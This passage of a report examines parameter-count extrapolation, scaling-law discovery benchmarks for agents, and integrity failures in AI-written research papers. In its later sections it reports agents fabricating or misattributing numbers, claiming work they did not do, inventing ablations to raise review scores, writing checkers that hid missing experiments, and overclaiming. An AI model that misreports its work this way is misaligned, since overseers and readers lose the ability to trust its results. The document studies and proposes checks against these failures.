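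That argument only gives a minimum. To get an actual estimate, Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the country in which a mountain called Tadekho Hill stands. A correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. (Partly correct answers about researchers earned half a point.) A model's overall score was the average of its seven tier scores. Li tested 89 models with public parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, and fitted the line

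A = 0.132 + 0.147 · log₁₀ N

where A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Only the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so this isn't a power law, but it is a scaling law in the same sense: every tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points. R² was 0.917.

Li then inverted the fit, which means solving the equation for N:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which corresponds to about 9.8 trillion parameters using the rounded coefficients. Li reported 9.7 trillion, six times the size of the largest model in the fit.

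Solving the curve for size puts the score in an exponent, so small errors in the score become large errors in the size. An error of five percentage points in the score changes the estimated size by a factor of 10^(0.05/0.147), or about 2.2, even though it would look minor on a plot of scores against size.

Li reported a 90% prediction interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. Models typically lay 0.042 from the line, and with 89 models the 90% multiplier is 1.66, so the interval extends by 1.66 × 0.042/0.147 = 0.47 on the logarithmic scale. That is a factor of 3.0 in each direction, or ninefold from end to end. The slope was much more certain. Li's figures imply a 95% interval of about 0.138 to 0.156 if the 89 models count as independent, but many belong to the same families, so the true interval is probably wider. Even with a well-measured slope, the predictions were poor for models that were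 unusual for their size. When Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others, Nvidia's version of a 70-billion-parameter model came out at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, came out at 18 billion.

The direction of the regression also changes the estimate for GPT-5.5 by several trillion parameters. Li predicted scores from sizes, then inverted the equation to estimate size from score. Predicting log N directly from the score would move each estimate towards the average of the fitted models, by a share of the distance equal to 1 − R². If that average is anywhere between 10 and 100 billion parameters, the same data would put GPT-5.5 at 5.5 to 6.6 trillion. Li's choice is defensible, because this adjustment only makes sense for a new model that resembles the fitted ones, and GPT-5.5 presumably doesn't.

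### A floor under the scores

After the estimates spread on Twitter, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis in a LessWrong post, *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They found that Claude Code had written much of the code and that the code didn't do what the paper described. According to the paper, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code replaced every negative tier score with zero.

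That floor mainly helped small models, which tend to guess when they don't know. A model that guesses wrong on all 200 questions in a hard tier should score −1 for the tier, but the code gave it 0. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, models with under 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the floor and −0.39 without it, while models with over 500 billion dropped only from 0.57 to 0.51. Removing the floor therefore made the line almost twice as steep, at about 0.28 per tenfold increase in size. On a steeper line, a given difference in score corresponds to a smaller difference in parameters.

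They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including about a quarter of the questions about researchers. One question asked for the country where Cape Simpson is and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. Another counted "databases" as a wrong answer for Dan Suciu, a computer scientist whose most cited work is on databases. A model could lose a point on such questions despite answering correctly.

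Correcting both problems gave an estimate of 1.46 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Most of the change came from removing the floor. When Li later reran the fit for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning, removing the floor alone lowered the estimate from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion.

Benjamin and Lawrence report that removing the floor lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the prediction factor from 3.0 to 5.7. The 0.815 and 5.7 may reflect both corrections together, because Li's rerun without the floor gave an R² of 0.784, and 5.7 is also the factor in Benjamin and Lawrence's fully corrected table. Either way, the scatter around the line grew by more than its slope did. After correction, an error of 0.05 in the score changed the estimate by a factor of only 1.5, but models typically missed the line by about three times as much as before.

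The corrected estimate of 1.46 trillion is well below the original interval's lower bound of 3.2 trillion. That interval accounted for the models' scatter around the fitted line but not for a different scoring rule or a better set of questions, which changed the estimate more than the scatter did.

### Which version is right?

A commenter on the post asked why removing the floor should count as a correction, arguing that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that this one predicted the sizes of known models better with the floor than without it. The objection has some merit, because a paper should describe the analysis that was used, but that requirement doesn't determine which analysis is better. The table gives size estimates, in billions of parameters, for some models whose size is public.

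| Model | Actual size | Li's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The corrected estimates are closer for three of the four large models and further off for the small one. (Kimi K2.5 is a slightly unfair test of the original, because Li used its answers to choose the fifth-tier questions, which inflated its score.) For an extrapolation beyond 1.6 trillion, accuracy probably matters more among large models than among tiny ones, but four large models are too few to settle which estimates are better.

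The best argument for extrapolating is that the line looks straight. When Benjamin and Lawrence fitted only the models with up to 100 billion parameters, the slope was still about 0.15, close to the slope for the full range. Extending that line would have roughly predicted the performance of models ten times larger. Li explains the straightness by noting that performance on each tier follows an S-curve as models grow. By the time one tier levels off, the next has started to rise, so the average of all seven climbs steadily.

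Above the tested range, that reasoning depends on a tier where the open models scored close to zero. On the sixth tier, their scores rose by only 0.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of them, scored 1.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.5%. Since each tier makes up a seventh of the total, this added 0.055 to its overall score and multiplied its estimated size by about 2.4. The calibration data can't be used to determine how large a model has to be to score 38.5% on these questions. Li put a question in the sixth tier if Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer it and Kimi K2.5 couldn't, and Google hasn't disclosed the size of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

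Leaving out one model at a time doesn't test extrapolation, because each prediction could draw on other models of similar size, except at the very top of the range. The typical error in that test was a factor of 1.59, and predictions for 87.6% of the models were within a factor of three. Li acknowledges that the fit had only two calibration points above 1 trillion and advises treating estimates above that size as more uncertain than the stated interval.

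Li describes the estimates as "effective knowledge capacity", measured in parameters of a typical open model. If GPT-5.5 was trained on richer data than the open models were, it could hold as much knowledge as a 9.7-trillion-parameter open model while being much smaller. This is a more modest claim than saying that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, although the paper's title refers to estimating parameter counts.

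### Li's reply and revision

Li replied under the post that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code, dataset and website in about four days, to test how well the agent could coordinate such work. Nobody had reviewed the results before publication, and Li had known the paper was premature. Li also listed estimates under different analysis choices, some of which appear below. They are for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning, so the original analysis gives 8.8 trillion instead of 9.7 trillion.

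| Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | Models in the fit | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the paper) | Yes | 89 | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| −1 | No | 89 | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| −0.5 | Yes | 89 | 0.920 | 8.3 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| −0.5 | No | 89 | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| 0 | No effect | 89 | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
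| 0 | No effect | 37 | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

The last row uses only mixture-of-experts models, which activate a fraction of their parameters for each word they process.

Li had chosen the settings to maximise R² among the open models, but R² is a poor guide here. The three fits with an R² above 0.9 are hardly distinguishable by that measure, yet their estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differ by a factor of two. R² also isn't strictly comparable between rows, because each scoring rule changes the scores being fitted. Benjamin and Lawrence replied that a penalty of 0.25 gave an even higher R² of 0.925, but that its predictions for the closed models "seemed quite low". Choosing the settings by whether the predictions look plausible would be no better, since the method is meant to estimate something that nobody outside the companies knows.

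Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method cannot yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. A revised version of Li's paper removes the penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can't fall below zero and it no longer matters whether the code has a floor. With a cleaned set of questions and 93 open models, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters.

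Dropping the penalty makes the analysis harder to tune but changes which models look large. Without it, a model that refuses to answer scores no better than one that guesses, and guesses are sometimes right. With no penalty, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which often guesses, and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses to answer. With a penalty of 2 points, the estimates are 1.3 and 1.5 trillion. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

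### Claims that survived the reanalysis

Benjamin and Lawrence warn readers not to treat their own figure of 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate either. They couldn't remove every ambiguous question, and they worried that the hard questions came from only two kinds of source. They take the gap between 9.7 trillion and 1.5 trillion as evidence that the method is unreliable, and say they remain quite uncertain about the true size.

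Three of Li's other findings held up in all their tests. Among open models, knowledge of obscure facts rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of size. Their slope of 0.15 seems to apply to the scores with the floor, since removing the floor gives 0.28. Total parameters predict the knowledge of a mixture-of-experts model better than active parameters do. Li's R² values of 0.79 and 0.51 exaggerate the difference, because the active counts mostly fell between 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R². Active parameters were only about 13% worse when judged by the typical error in predicted size.

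The third finding concerns the "densing law", an earlier claim that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores at a given size should have risen by 0.0117 per month. Li estimated a monthly change of −0.0010, and every variation Benjamin and Lawrence tried gave an estimate within 0.004 of zero. They object only to the word "falsification", because the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall.

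All three describe patterns within the range of the data. The estimates for closed models depended on the same line holding for larger models, trained by other companies, on questions that the open models almost never answered.

### Agents that search for scaling laws

An AI system can still extrapolate well if it has the right data. Lin and colleagues introduced SLDBench at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In this test, agents receive the results of completed experiments and have to find a law that predicts larger ones. Lin and colleagues also built SLDAgent. A person fitting a scaling law often takes the formula as given and adjusts its constants, but SLDAgent evolves the formula together with the program that fits it. According to *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), SLDAgent's laws extrapolated better than established human-derived laws on the benchmark's eight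 scenarios.

Meng and colleagues extended the test to 30 harder tasks drawn from real training records, including the losses of language models and the accuracy of image models. They ran eight agent systems three times on each task. The score is again R², but it now compares an agent's predictions with results from larger experiments that were hidden from the agent. This is a much tougher measure than the R² of a fitted line, and it is negative if the predictions are worse than guessing the average of those results.

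With all the available data, the eight systems had median scores between 0.72 and 0.75. A standard power-law formula fitted to the same data scored 0.455. This comparison favors the agents because Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which the standard formula scored 0.8 or less. Even so, the agents found formulas that extrapolated reasonably well on tasks where the standard formula often didn't.

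### Letting the agent choose the experiments

Research agents usually also have to decide what to measure. In the second part of the test, the agents saw a list of possible experiments and the resources each required, such as the computation needed to train a model. They requested results in batches, revised their formula after each batch and stopped when they chose to. The table gives the results for five of the eight systems.

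| Model running the agent | Median score with all data | Median score with own choice of data | Median share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% |

Every system did worse when it chose its own data, and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from first place to seventh. Across all eight systems, the share of runs that produced no usable prediction or did no better than guessing the average rose from 11% to 32%. In 67 runs the agent bought everything on the list, and those runs scored about as well as the runs that received all the data at the start, so buying the data in stages didn't cause the drop.

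The agents preferred low-cost experiments, and on average each system spent between 8% and 44% of the cost of the full set. They had no spending limit and cost didn't affect the score, but the instructions said spending would be reported, so it was reasonable to economise. However, in about 27% of runs, the agent either left out a whole group of experiments, such as one model architecture, or failed to vary two settings independently when the list of experiments would have allowed it. One Hy4-Preview run, which scored −83.3, collected 51 results but none for two of the batch sizes at a learning rate that appeared in the hidden test.

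In another failure, an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict the errors of image models from the number of training samples. It bought eight results in each of four cheap groups and only two early results in each of 14 others, then assumed without testing that one exponent applied to all of them. Some predictions were for sample counts 1,000 times the largest it had bought in that group. The agent scored −10.8, and the 14 sparsely sampled groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. A few larger experiments in those groups could have shown whether the exponent applied there.

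Spending more doesn't guarantee a better law. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median score at 4% of the full cost, while DeepSeek V4 Flash spent over four times as much and came last. Results also varied a good deal by chance. Depending on the system, 20% to 47% of tasks had both positive and negative scores across their three repeats, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

Meng and colleagues also tested simple rules for choosing experiments, using the standard formula. At 2% of the full cost, choosing the least expensive experiments in every group gave a median score of −1.46. A rule that visited the groups in the same order but chose experiments across the cost range, including the most expensive, scored about zero. Both results are poor, but the difference again favours a wide range of sizes, since the expensive experiments are usually the large ones.

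The agent in the invented paper faces the same choice. If the power law holds and the scatter stays at 15%, one extra run with 1,280 agents would narrow the prediction factor for a team of 10,000 from 13 to 2.3. Repeating the run at each of the four original sizes once would narrow it to 2.9 with less than an eighth of the compute, but those runs couldn't reveal a ceiling that begins above 80 agents.

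## How AI-written reports come to say more than their data

A research agent can choose its runs well, fit a sensible curve and still write an abstract that goes further than its results.

### Four kinds of reporting failure

People tend to call any false statement in an AI-written paper a fabrication, so the word covers at least four different faults. A check that catches one can miss the others.

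| Fault | What is wrong | Example in a scaling study | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody produced the number | The paper reports 231 tasks for a team of 160, but the agent never ran that simulation | Search the result files |
| Misattribution | The number is real but belongs to something else | The paper gives 107.7 tasks as the average of five runs with 80 agents, but it comes from a single run | Trace the number to its run |
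| False explanation | The result is right and the reason is wrong | The paper credits higher output per agent to specialisation, but agents in every team did the same mix of work | Test what the explanation predicts at another setting |
| Overclaiming | The statement is stronger than the evidence | The paper turns four runs into a "law" | Compare the wording with the design |

The misattributed average could mislead a reader as badly as a made-up average, because it presents the result of one noisy run as the average of five. The overclaim is the hardest error to catch by checking numbers, because an auditor who traced every figure in the invented paper to its source would find nothing wrong.

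### 135 papers and an integrity check

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published the results of their benchmark, *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each, they set out what a successful paper would have to contain. Nine AI agents attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

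OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra then judged each of the 135 papers four times, using the code and logs as well as the text. A paper had to report the work behind it honestly, include everything the task required, and meet the scientist's own standard. None met all three conditions, and 114 failed the first, the integrity check.

GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5 and three open-weight models, never passed it.

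A paper could fail the check for several reasons at the same time:

| Integrity fault | Papers (of 135) |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports baseline results | 15 |
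| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

"Misleading comparisons or conclusions" is the category closest to overclaiming, and all 21 papers in it came from the six agents that never passed. But 21 in 135 isn't a rate of overclaiming, because the category also covers other faults, and the judge worked through a list of questions written for each problem, so it could miss an exaggeration that no question covered. Lee and colleagues also didn't score scaling claims separately, although one of the benchmark's problems asks for a quantum algorithm whose resource use grows more slowly with the size of the task.

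The pass mark was also strict. Each paper had to meet every integrity criterion that applied to it, about 18 on average. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the rest, would pass only about 40% of the time. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria, GPT-6-Astra passed on 13 papers and the next two agents on nine each. The other six agents still passed on none, so strictness doesn't explain their results. They met between 54% and 67% of the criteria on average.

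GPT-6-Astra judged its own papers along with everyone else's, which is a reason to distrust its first-place ranking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Opus passed 12 of them, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six. They disagreed on eight papers, and Opus was the more lenient judge on seven of those. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by open-weight agents, with Anthropic's in between.

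So the ranking of these groups looks more reliable than the figure of 114. Opus was more lenient with all three groups, and most lenient with Anthropic's agents. It may favour its own company's models, but with 30 papers the pattern could be chance. Nobody has checked which judge agrees more closely with human experts.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed the original judge's verdicts to see what the failures consisted of. Papers failed 52% of the criteria about matching the code, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values. Typically, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

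They then checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand against the agents' result files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 genuine results, 158 matched the paper's description, 47 were in the files but misattributed, and six had no source in the files. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in those papers, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

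Even the six with no source weren't necessarily made up. Some came from earlier literature, and an agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

The misattributed numbers included a standard deviation presented as an error, and a baseline's score presented as the new method's. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Some papers reported the result from a single seed as an average over several. That mistake does the most harm in a scaling study, because the scatter between seeds determines how precisely the study can estimate the exponent.

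In their sample of 211 results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included extra numbers that their software had already verified, so the 53 unsupported results don't give an error rate. They also left out whole numbers, which are mostly counts and dates. The sample therefore excludes a false claim of "ten seeds", which matters as much to a scaling claim as a wrong exponent does. The finding that most unsupported numbers are real but misplaced applies to measured results, not to statements about how much work an agent did.

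### Tracing a number automatically

Automatically searching the agent's files for each reported number catches few of the unsupported ones. Between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the files, since a misattributed number is by definition a real one.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at the words around the number. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported value. It then compares the words near the number in the paper with the labels attached to each entry:

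score = (words in common) / √(words in either × words near the claim)

If eight words appear near the claim, six on the entry and three in both, the score is 3/√(11 × 8), or 0.32. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, which for a reported 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and none of the altered values scores as high.

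One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker's best match was an entry of 0.87487 labelled as the half-chain entropy in bits. The match scored 0.38, and the checker certified the reported value. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a training setting and scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The human labels agreed with the checker in both cases.

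Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were correct. It is much less useful for identifying wrong numbers, because it certified only about a quarter of all the results and most of the rest were correct too. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the sound numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker.

The checker could process 99 papers that contained suitable numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, and between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 14%, even though the original judge had rated its integrity highly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked only at a few headline numbers, which Opus reported correctly.

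The checker would probably certify the invented paper's exponent of 1.12, as long as the agent had saved it under a label such as "scaling exponent". A reader would then know where the exponent came from, but not whether it describes a law.

### Right results with wrong reasons

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied overclaiming by asking coding agents to tell muons from electrons by the light they give off in ice. A simulated detector recorded when each photon arrived, and the agents could vary the distance between the particle's path and the detector from 10 to 25 metres. The usual design was six simulations of 50 particles each, covering three distances for each kind of particle, so any general claim had to rest on very few settings.

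Eulig already knew one measure that works:

early fraction = (photons arriving within about 1 nanosecond of the first) / (all photons from that particle)

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so light from one short stretch of its path reaches the detector almost all at once, and a small amount arrives later. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. At 10 metres, the early fraction averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

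Another possible measure is the standard deviation of the arrival times. At 20 and 25 metres it is larger for muons by roughly 2 to 4 nanoseconds, but at 10 metres it is about the same for both particles. An agent that tests it at one distance can easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

Eulig ran 28 episodes, each a complete attempt by one agent, across four prompts. For each prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made one each. The last two columns count the attempts in which the agent's result held up but its explanation didn't.

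| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question and the simulation | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | Fixed distances and a required section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Measure supplied | The early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Misleading hint | A false statement that electrons have the higher early fraction | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

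An attempt counted as a case if the agent's method reproduced its result at the distances offered as evidence, but the agent either gave an explanation that contradicted its own data or claimed that the explanation covered distances where the data didn't support it. Seven attempts met this definition, and each had one of two faults described earlier.

Three were false explanations, all from Claude with the open-ended prompt. These agents correctly saw that early light matters, but they measured it as the share of photons arriving in the first 20% to 25% of the time between each particle's own first and last photons. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that the electron's compact shower gives its light a sharper leading edge.

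The leading edge is in fact sharper for muons. Electrons produced about eight times as many photons at that distance, which made it more likely that a few would arrive very late. Late arrivals stretch the time range, so most of the light falls into its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the share of light in the first quarter was the same for both. The agents noticed the difference fading and limited their claims to shorter distances, but they were wrong about why their measure worked.

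The other four attempts overclaimed. With the five-step prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated that the light from electrons is more spread out than the light from muons at every distance tested. This was true of its data at 10 metres, where the spread was 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. But in its own table, the spread was larger for muons at 20 metres (10.25 nanoseconds, compared with 9.10 for electrons) and at 25 metres.

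The one Claude attempt in this group is the oddest, because the agent checked the misleading hint against the data but did not check its own claim. It correctly rejected the hint, as did all five Claude agents given that prompt. It then chose the spread as its preferred measure and argued that geometry alone gives muon light a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own figure at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds, barely above the 6.52 for electrons.

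These results show that the failures happen, but they don't establish how often. The 28 attempts were not a random sample, because Eulig chose prompts that helped or misled the agents to different degrees. Even in a random sample of that size, seven cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 45%. There was also only one simulation, and Eulig alone decided which attempts counted. The models are well behind the current ones.

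### Checking the explanation at another setting

Eulig proposes a "regime-shift" check, which needs nothing but the agent's claim and a way to get more data:

1. Identify the reason that the agent gives for its result.
2. Work out what that reason predicts, including the direction, at a nearby setting that the agent didn't use to support it.
3. Find data at that setting, or run one more simulation.
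4. If the prediction is wrong, have a person review the claim.

The check flagged all four overclaims, using data the agents already had. The three false explanations needed a different test, in which Eulig calculated the correct early fraction from the same data. This test works only if someone already knows the right measure. Eulig designed both tests after classifying the attempts, so their catching all seven doesn't show how well they would work on new papers. Passing the check also doesn't prove an explanation right, because a wrong explanation can predict the correct direction.

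Noise can also lead a check to flag a claim for the wrong reason. Given the misleading hint, Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed that muon light is more spread out than electron light. The check flagged this because the agent's single run at 25 metres showed the opposite, with a spread of 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. But when Eulig pooled all the runs at 25 metres, muons had the larger spread, as the agent had said. Single runs at that distance got the direction wrong in 5 of 26 attempts. The claim did go too far, but because the two particles are nearly tied at 10 metres.

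Suppose the invented scaling study explains its exponent by saying that agents in larger teams specialise and so become more productive. Teams of 160 agents should then complete more tasks per agent than teams of 80, but one new run at each size would be a weak test of this. The fitted law predicts an increase of only 9%, while individual runs vary by about 15%. The larger team would complete more tasks per agent about 65% of the time if the law were true, and 50% of the time if team size had no effect on productivity. Comparing 80 agents with 1,280 would be a better test because the predicted increase is large enough to stand out from the noise. The larger team would then do better 94% of the time if the law were true, and still 50% of the time if team size had no effect.

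### Whether people do better

People overclaim too, as they did in the manuscript that announced ASI-ARCH's law of scientific discovery. The available studies don't measure overclaiming by people and AI systems in the same way, so they can't show whether AI systems do it more.

James, Xiao and colleagues (*RIGOURATE*, 2026) measured overstatement in 872 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions and matched each with evidence from the rest of the paper. Eight AI models scored the claims from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with and without the reviewers' comments. Two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the models' scores.

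To test what the scores respond to, James and colleagues reworded one paper's claim in several ways without changing the evidence. A version saying that the researchers "formally prove" an effect scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version that called it one of several effects scored 0.1. Replacing "output grew somewhat faster than the number of agents" with "law" in an abstract should also raise the score.

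But *RIGOURATE* presents a method and a dataset rather than a rate of overstatement, and it has no comparison group of AI-written papers. Someone could apply the method to papers by research agents. It would catch inflated wording but not a hidden confounder or an unreported run, because it uses only the evidence each paper presents.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared AI with people on a different task, summarising scientific texts. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the original texts. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. An overgeneralised summary might state that output grows faster than team size but omit that the teams had 10 to 80 agents.

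AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation that human summaries did (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the human summaries had contained one, this odds ratio would imply that about 55% of the AI summaries did, which is less than three times as many, not five. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, also points out that the human summaries were all medical, and urges caution about the conclusions.

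Chatbots told to be accurate were twice as likely to overgeneralise as chatbots asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, but all of them date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued.

An agent writing an abstract is summarising its own results, so the same habit could well produce scaling overclaims. This is an inference, because Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of other people's work, and an agent may overclaim more or less when it describes experiments it ran itself.

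Misreported numbers are also common in human research. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. That figure can't be compared with the 114 failures in 135, because the two checks looked for different things.

None of these studies counts scaling claims made by people or AI. A proper count would collect AI-written papers that report a trend with size, record which ones call it a law, and compare each claim with the paper's runs, range of sizes and logs.

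### Proposed causes

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, blames the scientific literature. Journals publish successes more readily than failures, so a system that learns from papers sees too few failed ideas. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56.

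Chauhan then argues that an AI research system widens the gap as it searches the literature, writes up results and reviews its own output. Chauhan assigns these stages factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18, but acknowledges that they are assumptions loosely based on related research, not measurements of a working system. A direct test would have an agent write up the same results with two sets of background papers, only one of which included failures.

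The idea is plausible for scaling laws, since a researcher whose points don't fall on a line has less to publish. But it doesn't easily explain why agents differ so much. The nine agents in *Into the Unknown* could all search the same internet and presumably learned from much the same literature. Yet three of them produced no papers with misleading comparisons or conclusions, while the other six produced between three and five each.

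*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that pursuing good reviews can corrupt a paper. It describes a system that extends an existing paper and revises its draft in response to AI reviewers. When a reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score rose. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent results was not enough to stop this. Giving it a well-organised summary of the real results helped more, but the agent still invented some results.

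The most highly rated papers weren't the most honest. For one of the three papers that the system extended, Miyai and colleagues passed over drafts scoring 6.25 and 6.50 in favour of one scoring 6, because the higher-scoring drafts contained more false numbers and claims. They also found that the agent offered plausible but groundless reasons for good results and exaggerated what the figures showed. The reviewers saw only the text, so they could not compare it with the experiments. (Luo and colleagues' auditor did no better than chance under the same restriction.)

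These observations come from developing one system, which wrote 18 papers with a 2025 model, and Miyai and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison. They show that a reviewer's demand can prompt an agent to make up an experiment, and that the fabrication can succeed. Nobody has tested whether the same pressure leads an agent to call a trend a "law", although doing so takes even less effort than making up an experiment.

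Having to hand in a paper may also push an agent to overclaim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a trial in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' manuscripts. An agent in that position can describe plenty of code and results but can conclude little from them.

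Weak self-checking is the third common explanation. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had been too easily satisfied with its own work. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same program. The checker reported that 41 of 41 experiments had finished because the four missing ones were never on its list. Any claim about how those families changed between the two settings would have had no data to support it.

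A behaviour found in 58 of 64 runs can't explain much about which papers fail, because nearly all the runs share it. Experiments that vary the amount of checking would be more informative, and Eulig's test of a five-step prompt comes close to that. When the prompt required a section on what could be wrong, wrong explanations among the Claude agents fell from three in five to none in five. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. The prompt also fixed the distances, so the extra scrutiny may not have caused the drop, and four of the five agents avoided the problem by giving up on timing. Both Gemini agents failed with the same prompt. A lack of understanding doesn't always explain the failures either, since the agents in Epoch AI's study knew that their repeated runs inflated the scores.

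Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a fourth possibility, that long runs leave messier records and so cause more misreporting. After allowing for differences between agents and between problems, they found almost no link between running time and failing the integrity check. Papers that failed did take longer, with a median of 9.2 hours compared with 2.3 for those that passed, but the slower agents were also less reliable.

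## Tests that separate a robust trend from an artefact

A reviewer can follow a fixed order when checking for the errors described so far, starting with the checks that later ones depend on. For example, there is little point in simulating 10,000 agents to test a prediction if the larger teams were also allowed more tokens.

| Step | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim, the measure of output, the fit and the null hypothesis (β = 1) before the runs | Choosing a measure or fit because of its result | A bad design that the author follows faithfully |
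| Spread the sizes over at least a factor of 100 | A bend too gentle to show over a short range | A bend above the largest size |
| Run several independent seeds at every size | Noise that looks like a trend | A bias that affects every seed |
| Keep everything except team size fixed, or vary it separately | An effect of tokens, time or task supply | A confounder that nobody thought of |
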